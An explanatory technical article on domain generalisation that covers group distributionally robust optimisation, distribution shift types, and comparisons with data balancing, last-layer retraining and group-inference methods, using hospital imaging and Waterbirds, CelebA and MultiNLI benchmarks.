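# Worst-group optimisation, discrepancy minimisation and meta-learning for generalising to unseen environments

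## Several training environments and a new one at test time

In machine learning, domain generalisation is the problem of using labelled data from several sources to train a model that predicts well on data from a new source. Ordinary training assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, but in practice they often do not. When a hospital buys a different scanner, or a biologist puts up a camera in a different forest, a model that did well on held-out data from its training sources can do much worse. Developers usually know which source each training example came from, and over the past fifteen years or so researchers have proposed many ways of using that knowledge during training.

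A good running example is tumour detection in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts between training and test data. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues trained a neural network on lymph-node slides from three hospitals to decide whether a small patch of a slide contains tumour, then tested it on slides from a fourth. The training set has 302,436 patches from 30 slides, ten per hospital, and the test set has 85,054 patches from ten slides (*Accuracy on the Line*, 2021). Half of the patches show tumour, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The network's accuracy was 93.2% at the hospitals it had trained on and 70.3% at the new one.

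The 23-point gap is large, but it may not be due entirely to the change of hospital. Results varied by five or six points from run to run, and the higher figure is probably inflated because it comes from other patches of the same slides used in training. The new hospital's slides might also be harder to read, a possibility that Koh and colleagues warn this kind of comparison does not rule out. Koh and colleagues also cite earlier work that identifies differences in staining, the dye that makes cells visible, as the main source of variation between hospitals in similar data.

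*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) gives a second hospital example. It trained a model on chest X-rays pooled from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai, and tested it at a third, in Indiana. The AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing), was 0.931 on new patients from the two training systems together and 0.815 in Indiana. Much of that 0.931 did not reflect diagnostic skill, because pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and only 1.2% of the NIH ones, so ranking patients by hospital alone already gives 0.861. The model scored 0.733 on NIH patients alone and 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone.

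Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital system an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images, partly because of a metal token that technicians place in the corner. They then drew training sets that differed only in their disease rates. With pneumonia at 5% in both systems, the AUC was 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it rose to 0.899 internally and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The token is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label can change elsewhere. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found the same pattern in COVID-19 models, which were accurate on X-rays from familiar sources and poor on X-rays from other sources.

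### Environments, groups and average risk

An environment, which much of the literature calls a domain, is a source of data with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. There are $m$ training environments, numbered $e = 1, \dots, m$, and in the tumour case $m = 3$. Environment $e$ has the distribution $P_e(X, Y)$, where $X$ is the input and $Y$ the label, and supplies $n_e$ labelled examples $(x_i^e, y_i^e)$, for a total of $n = n_1 + \dots + n_m$ examples across all environments.

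A group is any subset of the training data that the developer defines in advance. It can be an environment, or cut across environments by combining a label with some attribute. For example, photographs of two kinds of bird on two kinds of background fall into four groups, such as waterbirds on land.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) splits the predictor into two parts, $f(x) = w(\phi(x))$. The feature extractor $\phi$ turns an input into a list of numbers, its features, and the classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction. In a deep network, $w$ is typically the last layer and $\phi$ is everything before it. This split helps distinguish methods that constrain only the features from methods that constrain how the classifier uses them.

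A loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ measures the error on one example. The risk of a predictor in an environment is its expected loss there:

$$R_e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_e}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big].$$

Empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, pools all the training data and minimises the average loss:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{e=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n_e} \ell\big(f(x_i^e), y_i^e\big) \;=\; \min_f \; \sum_{e=1}^{m} \frac{n_e}{n}\,\hat R_e(f),$$

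where $\hat R_e$ is the average loss on the examples from environment $e$. ERM makes no use of the division into sources and is the baseline for every other method. The right-hand side also shows a weakness. If three hospitals supply 8,000, 1,000 and 1,000 images, and the average losses are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, the pooled loss is 0.15, and a hospital that the model serves badly hardly shows up in it.

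What the developer wants is a low risk $R_{\text{new}}(f)$ in a new environment, from which there are no data at all during training. Since that environment is unknown, the goal has to cover a set of candidates. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, write the common worst-case version as

$$\min_f \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{test}}} R_e(f),$$

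where $\mathcal{E}_{\text{test}}$ is the set of environments that might turn up. They add that this is often too pessimistic, because nobody picks the next hospital in order to embarrass the model. One alternative, which Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, describe in their survey, treats training and new environments as random draws from one large population of environments and minimises the average risk over that population. With three hospitals, that is an average estimated from three draws.

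### How environments can differ

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while $P(Y \mid X)$, the chance of each label given the input, stays the same. Suppose that in every hospital 80% of patches with densely packed cells contain tumour, and 10% of other patches do. If half of hospital A's patches are dense but only a fifth of hospital B's are, then 45% of patches at A contain tumour, compared with 24% at B. The best predictor is the same in both hospitals. A model trained at A can still do badly at B if it had too little capacity or too few examples to learn the kind of patch common at B.

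In label shift, the proportion of each label changes, but $P(X \mid Y)$, the distribution of inputs within each class, stays the same. Suppose a shadow appears on the X-rays of 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of patients without it. A patient with a shadow then has a 79% chance of having pneumonia where 30% of patients have it, but an 8% chance where 1% do.

Conditional shift, which many authors call concept shift, is a change in the relationship between inputs and labels. Suppose that at both hospital A and hospital B, half of the X-rays carry a metal marker and half of the patients are sick. At A, 80% of the marked patients and 20% of the unmarked ones are sick, and at B these percentages are swapped. Counting markers and diagnoses separately would reveal no difference between the hospitals.

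Finally, only the mixture of known groups may change, which Koh and colleagues call subpopulation shift. For example, a model might be right on 95% of ward patients and 60% of outpatients. Its overall accuracy is 91.5% with nine ward patients to each outpatient, and 63.5% with the proportions reversed. Every patient still belongs to a known group, so the natural measure is worst-group accuracy, which is 60% in both cases.

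Real shifts tend to combine these. In the pneumonia study, both the disease rates and the patients differed. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners used on people too ill to move, while all the Indiana images came from outpatients. The labelling rule also differed, because the Mount Sinai labels counted a case as positive even when the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Many methods nonetheless assume that $P(Y \mid X)$ is fixed. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) argues that this assumption easily fails when the label causes the input, as a disease causes a shadow in an image, and that it is then more sensible to expect $P(X \mid Y)$ to stay fixed.

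### No data from the target, labelled or not

Domain adaptation is closely related to domain generalisation and easy to confuse with it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz distinguish the two by their training data. In both problems the developer has labelled sets from each training environment, but only in adaptation does the developer also have an unlabelled set from the target, the environment where the model will run. For example, if the fourth hospital sends undiagnosed slides before training starts, the developer can see that its stain is paler, and can adjust the colours or give more weight to the training slides that look similar.

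Several methods for domain generalisation began as methods for domain adaptation. A guarantee that depends on comparing training inputs with target inputs no longer applies when the target inputs are unavailable during training.

### Inside and outside the convex hull

Whether the training environments tell us anything about a new one depends partly on where it lies relative to them. Take two hospitals and keep just two facts per patient, marked or unmarked and sick or healthy. Each hospital is then a list of four probabilities, in the order marked and sick, marked and healthy, unmarked and sick, unmarked and healthy:

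$$P_1 = (0.45,\ 0.05,\ 0.05,\ 0.45), \qquad P_2 = (0.40,\ 0.10,\ 0.10,\ 0.40).$$

In hospital 1, 90% of marked patients are sick, and in hospital 2, 80%. The convex hull of the two consists of all mixtures

$$P_\lambda = \lambda P_1 + (1-\lambda) P_2, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1,$$

which is the line segment between the two points. With three environments it is a triangle, and in general it contains every mixture whose weights are non-negative and sum to one.

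Risk is an average over examples, so a predictor's risk on a mixture of two environments is the same mixture of its two risks, $\lambda R_1(f) + (1-\lambda) R_2(f)$, and cannot exceed the larger of them. For example, a predictor that calls every marked patient sick and every unmarked one healthy errs on 10% of patients in hospital 1 and 20% in hospital 2, so it errs on at most 20% in any mixture of the two. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove in general that minimising the worst risk over every mixture in the hull is the same problem as minimising the worst risk over the training environments, which is what group DRO does.

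Suppose a new hospital puts its markers mostly on healthy patients, so that $P_{\text{new}} = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)$. This point is on the same line, at $\lambda = -7$, far outside the segment. The marker-based predictor errs on 90% of patients there, compared with at most 20% in training.

This new hospital differs from the others in a direction in which they already differed from each other, but many new hospitals will differ in other directions. If a hospital uses a stain colour that no training slide has, its environment is off the line, and the training risks put no limit on its risk. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* argues that predicting well in new environments often means going outside the hull, since environments can vary in many ways. Its method, though, assumes the milder case, in which new environments differ in the same directions as the training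 ones, possibly by more. Three hospitals span only a triangle in a space with one dimension for every possible pair of image and label, so a truly new hospital almost certainly falls outside the hull, unlike a changed mixture of known groups, which is inside by definition.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Suppose that in all three training hospitals, every patch with dense cells is also darkly stained and contains tumour, and every patch with sparse cells is pale and healthy. The fourth hospital uses a weaker dye, and all of its patches are dense and pale. The training data fit both the rule that tumour goes with density, which would mean every patch at the fourth hospital contains tumour, and the rule that tumour goes with dark staining, which would mean every patch there is healthy.

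Both worlds are consistent with every training example, so any training method, however it uses the hospital labels, returns the same predictor in both. If that predictor labels a share $p$ of the new patches as tumour, its accuracy is $p$ in one world and $1-p$ in the other, which averages to 50%. More training hospitals with the same pattern would not help, and neither would unlabelled slides from the fourth hospital, because those look identical in both worlds. A pathologist would rule out the second world at once, but only by using knowledge of tumours that the data do not contain.

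More varied data help, but they do not remove the need to assume something about the new environment. Suppose density predicts tumour equally well in all three hospitals, while the usefulness of the stain varies from one to the next. Density is then the better feature to rely on, but relying on it still assumes that what held in three hospitals will hold in a fourth. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore say that every method must assume some invariance between training and test environments, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) likewise notes that generalising to arbitrary environments is impossible without further structure.

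Theoretical work states such assumptions explicitly. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) mentions earlier results for test environments that are mixtures of the training ones. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) instead requires the training environments together to cover every value of the factors that cause the label. It cites a proof by Ahuja and colleagues that the task is impossible without this coverage, even in a simple linear setting. The dense, pale patches violate a similar requirement, because density and stain never varied separately in the training data.

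The developer also cannot check the assumption in advance. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) points out that, without labels from the target, nobody can verify that only the inputs or only the label proportions have changed, so nobody can predict how well a method will do on a given dataset. In domain generalisation, the target inputs are missing as well. Holding out one training hospital helps, but it tests the assumption only on hospitals the developer already has data from, so the choice of method depends largely on what the developer believes about the new environment.

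| Family | What it assumes about the new environment |
|---|---|
| ERM | It resembles the pooled training data. |
| Worst-group training (group DRO) | It is some mixture of the training groups. |
| Feature alignment | Features that look alike across the training environments look the same there and predict the label in the same way. |
| Simulated shifts (MLDG) | It differs from the training environments much as they differ from each other. |
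| One predictor everywhere | A classifier that is optimal on the same features in every training environment is optimal there too. |
| One level of loss everywhere | It differs in the same directions as the training environments do, possibly by more. |

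## Training for the worst group

In the earlier example of three hospitals with losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, the third hospital barely affects the average that ERM minimises. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the largest group loss, here 0.6, so training can lower the objective only by improving the model at the third hospital. Researchers first proposed group DRO for label shift and for shifts between data sources. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) made it work for large neural networks, and later studies usually test this version.

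### The worst mixture is a single group

Distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO, is a broader family of methods. The developer picks a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions that might turn up at test time, and training minimises the worst expected loss over that set:

$$\min_f \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big].$$

In group DRO, $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every mixture of $m$ groups. For a fixed model, the group risks $R_1(f), \dots, R_m(f)$ are constants, so the risk on a mixture is linear in the mixture's weights $q_1, \dots, q_m$. Suppose two groups have losses of 0.2 and 1.2. Moving a tenth of the weight from the first group to the second raises the average loss by 0.1, whatever the starting weights, so the worst mixture has all its weight on the second group.

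With more groups, the possible weights form a simplex $\Delta_m$ (a triangle for three groups, a tetrahedron for four). A linear function on a simplex peaks at a corner, where a single group has all the weight. Therefore

$$\max_{q \in \Delta_m} \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g R_g(f) \;=\; \max_{g} R_g(f),$$

and a search over infinitely many mixtures becomes a comparison of $m$ numbers. In training, the average loss over the $n_g$ examples in each group stands in for the risk:

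$$\min_f \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \,:\, g_i = g} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big).$$

This requires a group label for every training example. The model doesn't take the label as an input, so it can still run on test data with unknown groups.

Much earlier work on DRO used a different set, a ball containing every distribution within some divergence of the training distribution. A ball needs no group labels and covers many kinds of shift, but a large one also contains distributions that would never occur in practice. For example, a ball might be wide enough to allow all the weight to fall on any 1% of the training examples. With 4,795 photographs, the worst case would then be the 48 with the highest loss, which could be a mix of blurred and mislabelled pictures. Sagawa and colleagues argue that optimising for such cases makes a model too pessimistic, and that groups let the developer restrict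 the set to plausible shifts.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) proves that group DRO with groups of equal size is a special case of a distance-based problem. The proof uses distances between points that leave only the individual groups in the set of distributions considered.

### The algorithm and its guarantee

Computing every group's loss on the full dataset before each update would be slow. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a running weight $q_g$ for each group and alternate between updating the weights and updating the model's parameters $\theta$. With step sizes $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$, one round goes as follows:

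1. Pick a group $g$ at random, with equal chances, and draw an example $(x, y)$ from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q\, \ell(f_\theta(x), y))$.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
4. Take a gradient step on the model, scaled by the group's weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla_\theta\, \ell(f_\theta(x), y)$.

In practice, each round uses a mini-batch, so several groups can change weight at once. Suppose two groups have weights of 0.5 each, losses of 0.2 and 1.2, and $\eta_q = 1$. Step 2 gives $0.5\,e^{0.2} \approx 0.61$ and $0.5\,e^{1.2} \approx 1.66$. Dividing by their sum, 2.27, gives new weights of about 0.27 and 0.73, so the second group's gradient counts 2.7 times as much as the first's. If the losses stay the same, the next round gives 0.12 and 0.88. The weights stop changing once the two losses are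 equal, and they shift back only if the first group's loss becomes larger. A smaller step size makes the change more gradual. With $\eta_q = 0.1$, the first round gives 0.475 and 0.525.

An earlier algorithm switched at each step to the group with the highest average loss, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Their version shifts between groups gradually and adds less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training.

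It also has a convergence guarantee. Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the amount by which the worst-group loss, for the average of the parameters over $T$ steps, exceeds the lowest worst-group loss that any parameters could achieve. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T] \;\le\; 2m\sqrt{\frac{10\,\big(B_\Theta^2 B_\nabla^2 + B_\ell^2 \log m\big)}{T}},$$

where $B_\Theta$ limits the size of the parameters, $B_\nabla$ the slope of the loss, and $B_\ell$ the loss itself. Halving the bound takes four times as many steps. The bound is also quite loose. With four groups and all three constants equal to 1, it takes about 150,000 steps to fall to 0.1.

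In *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) reduced the number of examples needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum from order $m^2 \log m / \varepsilon^2$ to order $m \log m / \varepsilon^2$ by drawing one example from each of the $m$ groups at every step. This is within a factor of $\log m$ of the best order any algorithm can achieve, $m/\varepsilon^2$.

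Both guarantees require the loss to be convex in the parameters, which roughly means bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys where training could get stuck. Logistic regression meets this condition but deep networks don't, so for them the evidence for group DRO comes from experiments. When training passes over the same examples many times, the guarantee covers only the loss on those examples. A network can have a very low loss on every training group and still fail on new examples from one of those groups.

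### Why regularisation matters

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three datasets, each with a spurious feature they knew about in advance. They started from networks pretrained on large general datasets, ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text.

Waterbirds consists of bird photographs cut out and pasted onto new backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The dataset has 4,795 training images, and the smallest of its four groups, waterbirds on land, has 56. CelebA contains 162,770 celebrity photographs, and the task is to tell blond hair from dark. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 images. MultiNLI has 206,175 pairs of sentences, and the task is to tell whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Negation words such as "never" are much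 more common in contradictions. The smallest group, with 1,521 pairs, is those where the second sentence contains a negation but does follow from the first.

With the usual settings, group DRO made little difference on two of the three datasets. The networks were big enough to fit nearly every training example. When the loss is close to zero on every example, its average and its maximum over groups are also close to zero, so a model that is nearly optimal for ERM is nearly optimal for group DRO too. But the models generalised badly from the small groups. On CelebA, both methods reached at least 99.9% worst-group accuracy in training but 41.1% in testing.

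Waterbirds was an exception. Group DRO raised its worst-group test accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9%, even though both models fitted the training set perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues don't explain this, but many models can fit the same training set, and the group weights may have influenced which one training produced.

They then kept the networks from fitting every training example in two ways. One was to strengthen the $\ell_2$ penalty, which adds $\lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss to discourage large parameters. They raised $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The other was to stop training early, after one pass over the images or three over the text. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

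| Setting | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, DRO | MultiNLI, ERM | MultiNLI, DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Under the strong penalty on Waterbirds, the model couldn't fit every training example. ERM fit the small groups poorly, and its worst-group accuracy was only 35.7% even on the training data. Group DRO's was 97.5%, and most of that carried over to the test set because the penalty had also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy. With early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy was only slightly below ERM's, by 0.6 points on Waterbirds, 2.8 on CelebA and 1.4 on MultiNLI.

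The gaps within the lower rows somewhat overstate the benefit of group DRO, because regularisation made ERM worse. A developer using ERM on Waterbirds would pick the standard settings and get 60.0%, so it is fairer to compare 60.0% with group DRO's 86.0%, which is still a large gain. Stronger penalties did not help on MultiNLI, where only early stopping did.

### Correcting for the size of a group

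Even with a strong penalty, small groups generalise less well than large ones. In the regularised group DRO model on Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test for the smallest group, and by 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add an allowance for the expected gap to each group's training loss:

$$\min_f \; \max_g \left\{ \hat R_g(f) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}.$$

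Here $\hat R_g$ is the average training loss in group $g$, and $C$ is a constant the developer tunes. With $C = 2$, the allowance is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the largest group, which has 3,498 images. If their training losses are 0.10 and 0.30, the adjusted values are 0.37 and 0.33, so the small group counts as the worst even though its training loss is lower. The allowance has no effect in ERM, because adding a constant to an average doesn't change which model minimises it.

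The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. The results depend on $C$, and at $C = 4$ performance improved on the small groups but worsened on the large ones.

### Fixed weights instead of moving ones

An older and simpler remedy is to give small groups more weight from the start and keep those weights fixed. This method, called upweighting, weights each group by the inverse of its frequency, so an image of a waterbird on land counts about 62 times as much as an image from the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues implemented it by sampling every group equally often. They tuned the penalty and stopping point for all three methods.

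On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% with ERM, 88.0% with upweighting and 91.4% with group DRO. On CelebA, the figures were 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%. Upweighting thus achieved most of group DRO's gain over ERM on both image datasets. Group DRO's lead on Waterbirds may come from the group adjustment, since without it the method had reached only 84.6% and 86.0%. On MultiNLI, however, upweighting did slightly worse than ERM, at 64.8% against 66.4%, while group DRO reached 77.7%. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that upweighting overemphasised the rare group and so did worse on the others.

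If the loss is convex, better fixed weights could in principle have matched group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues prove that, in this case, some set of weights exists for which the group DRO solution also minimises the weighted loss. Finding those weights is no easier than solving the original problem, though, and the inverse of group size is only a guess at them.

If the loss isn't convex, there may be no fixed group weights that give the same solution as group DRO. Suppose there are two groups and three candidate models. Model A has losses of 0 and 1 on the two groups, model B has losses of 1 and 0, and model C has 0.6 on both. Model C has the lowest worst-group loss. But for any weights that sum to one, either A or B has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, while C always has 0.6, so no fixed weighting selects C. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with the same structure, in which the worst-group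 loss is 0.6 for group DRO and 1.0 for any weighting. Their example is about the two objectives, and doesn't establish that the group DRO algorithm would find a model like C in a deep network.

### Do simpler methods do as well?

Group DRO is more complicated than competing methods, and two influential papers argue that the added complexity is mostly unnecessary. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared it with two ways of balancing the groups: sampling every group equally often, as in upweighting, and subsampling, which discards data until every group is as small as the smallest. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method on each dataset and ran every combination five times.

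Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, went further and did not change how the network is trained. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), trains a network with plain ERM, discards its last layer, and fits a new one on a small dataset with groups of equal size. In the notation of the previous section, it keeps $\phi$ and replaces $w$.

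| Study | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | ERM | 63.7 | 47.8 | 66.4 |
| | Upweighting | 88.0 | 83.3 | 64.8 |
| | Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 |
| Idrissi and colleagues | ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 |
| | Equal sampling | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 |
| | Subsampling | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 |
| | Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | ERM | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 |
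| | DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 |

Subsampling each Waterbirds group to 56 images left 224 in total, less than 5% of the training set, but the model trained on them did as well as group DRO trained on all 4,795. Across the datasets, subsampling took a median of 5 minutes per pass over the data, compared with 39 for group DRO. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for a linear classifier that maximises the margin between classes, cutting all groups to the same size lowers the worst-group error if extreme values are fairly common in the data. The intuition is that larger groups contain more extreme examples, and these determine where such a classifier draws its boundary.

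Subsampling also depends less on regularisation. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weakly regularised models, worst-group accuracy fell by 10.3 points for group DRO, 12 for equal sampling and 1.5 for subsampling. They explain the difference using linear classifiers. If a line can separate the classes perfectly, unregularised logistic regression settles on the line with the widest margin, which depends only on the examples closest to it. Reweighting those examples doesn't move the line, but deleting some of them can.

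Kirichenko and colleagues attribute DFR's success to what the network has already learned through ERM. They trained a network with ERM on Waterbirds and got 73.8% worst-group accuracy on the normal test images. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 93.7%. The network had evidently learned to recognise birds, but its last layer relied too much on the background.

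The clearest objection to these results comes from MultiNLI, where group DRO beat the best balancing method by 8.4 points. Idrissi and colleagues accept this. They suggest that because only about 7% of the sentence pairs contain a negation, the spurious feature is useless for most of the data and the network has to learn the task properly anyway. Balancing would then do more harm than good, since subsampling keeps only 9,126 of 206,175 pairs. They conclude that balancing may work only in simpler cases, where the spurious feature dominates the data.

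Another reply is that DFR learns from minority examples that group DRO uses only for tuning. DFR fits the last layer on the validation set, which on Waterbirds isn't a random sample. Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird in it equally between land and water, which by a rough calculation gives about 140 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists a version of DFR that fits the last layer on training data instead. This version reaches 90.2% on Waterbirds, about the same as group DRO, but 80.7% on CelebA, where group DRO reaches 89.3%. Much of DFR's success on CelebA therefore seems to come from the held-out data. Kirichenko and colleagues would reasonably answer that anyone who has such data should train on it.

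DFR also can't recover features that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues built images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. They could still read the vehicle type from the network's features with high accuracy when the digit matched the label in 99% of training images, but not when it matched in all of them. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that DFR can improve performance on the worst group in real medical data, but that the model remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

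Broader comparisons don't show one method to be best overall. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained more than 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, and found that the algorithms helped with some types of group shift but not others. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested group DRO and DFR with scarce data and a validation set as skewed as the training set. Methods that use explanations of the model's decisions to correct it generally did better than both. However, this was not quite a normal test of group DRO, because they applied it to an already biased model instead of training with it from the start.

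Small differences between these methods deserve little attention. Each study's best Waterbirds figure falls between 87.1% and 91.4% for group DRO, but between 62.6% and 85.5% for ERM, so tuning the baseline can matter more than choosing between two good methods. When the spurious feature affects most of the data, subsampling and DFR are sensible first choices because they need little compute. The case for group DRO is strongest when the feature affects only a small part of the data, as on MultiNLI, but the evidence for this comes largely from one dataset.

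### Missing or noisy labels

All these methods need group labels somewhere, and labelling hundreds of thousands of images by background or gender is expensive. One solution is to infer the groups. Just Train Twice (JTT, 2021) briefly trains an ordinary model and collects its mistakes. A model that relies on the background should mostly misclassify waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. JTT then trains a second model on data that repeats the misclassified examples many times. In the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, JTT reaches 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA without any group labels in training. Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA) instead learns to predict group labels from a small labelled set, then runs group DRO on the predictions. It reaches 89.0% on Waterbirds, 89.8% on CelebA and 76.6% on MultiNLI, close to group DRO with true labels.

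Both methods still use group labels in the validation set, where they matter more than in training. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels, worst-group accuracy fell by 14.9 points for group DRO and 19.7 for JTT. *SAGE* (2026) lists JTT at 40.6% on CelebA without any group labels, which is no better than ERM. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) is one example of continuing work to remove this dependence. Yang and colleagues report that selecting the model with the best worst-class accuracy is a surprisingly effective stopgap, since class labels are always available.

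Group labels don't have to be exact to help. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment without the male label. They replaced it with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and four irrelevant ones, such as smiling and wearing glasses. Combined with hair colour, these attributes defined 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training on the original groups and 37.8% with ERM.

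Errors in the class labels do much more damage. Jo and colleagues flipped a share of the training labels at random and measured worst-group accuracy for group DRO. On Waterbirds it fell from 90.6% with clean labels to 72.9% with 10% flipped and 52.2% with 30% flipped. On CelebA it fell from 89.3% to 66.9% and 54.8% at the same noise rates. Group DRO gives more weight to groups with high loss, but mislabelled images also have high loss, and the model can lower it only by memorising the wrong labels.

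Jo and colleagues therefore weight examples by similarity rather than loss. Their method, POTER, gives more weight to training images that resemble correctly labelled validation images from the small groups. It scored 85.3% on Waterbirds with 30% of labels flipped. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also uses a small group-labelled set to weight individual examples, and its worst-group accuracy dropped only slightly with up to 40% of the other labels wrong. The small reference set was clean in both experiments, so a developer with noisy data would have to pay to check at least some labels.

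Some groups have a high loss because they are hard. Suppose one hospital's slides are so blurred that no model can get below a loss of 0.50, and the current loss is 0.52. A second hospital has a loss of 0.40 that could fall to 0.10. Group DRO concentrates on the first hospital, where the loss can barely improve. Zhang and colleagues describe a variant, minimax regret optimisation, that subtracts the best achievable loss from each group's loss. This leaves 0.02 for the first hospital and 0.30 for the second, so training concentrates on the second. A drawback is that the best achievable loss has to be estimated first. Zhang and colleagues themselves propose minimising the average of the $k$ worst group losses, so that a single outlier can't dominate.

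### Recent changes to the algorithm

Work from 2025 and 2026 has extended group DRO in several directions, including to data that can't leave the site where they were collected, which is common in medicine. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization over Decentralized Networks*, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2026) let each site keep its data and exchange information with other sites while they jointly minimise the largest local risk. Their guarantee applies to the model at each site, whereas earlier ones applied to an average of all the sites' models, which no site had. The error in this guarantee shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{(\log m)/T}$, and in their experiments the worst site did better than with existing methods.

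*A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (2026) addresses the gap between convex theory and neural networks with a min-max algorithm that doesn't require convexity. Group DRO is one application. The theory relies on a different assumption about the shape of the objective, so it still doesn't cover every network.

*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) is more relevant to new environments because it allows each group's distribution to be somewhat wrong. Before every update, its algorithm replaces each training example with an altered version that has a higher loss, subject to a penalty. It then computes the group losses on the altered examples and updates the weights and the model much as before. This extends the set of test distributions slightly beyond mixtures of the training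 groups, but the alterations may not resemble the actual differences between, say, two hospitals.

### New environments and signs of failure

Standard group DRO's guarantee covers only mixtures of its training groups, so it doesn't extend to a hospital with a new stain, which lies outside their convex hull. The experiments on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI don't test performance on new groups either, because their test sets contain the same groups as their training sets. For example, a model's 91.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds doesn't measure how well it classifies birds on snow.

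The method may still help in a new environment if it makes the model rely less on a spurious feature. Whether it does depends on how the developer defines the groups. If the background predicts the kind of bird equally well in every group, training for the worst group does not penalise the model for using the background.

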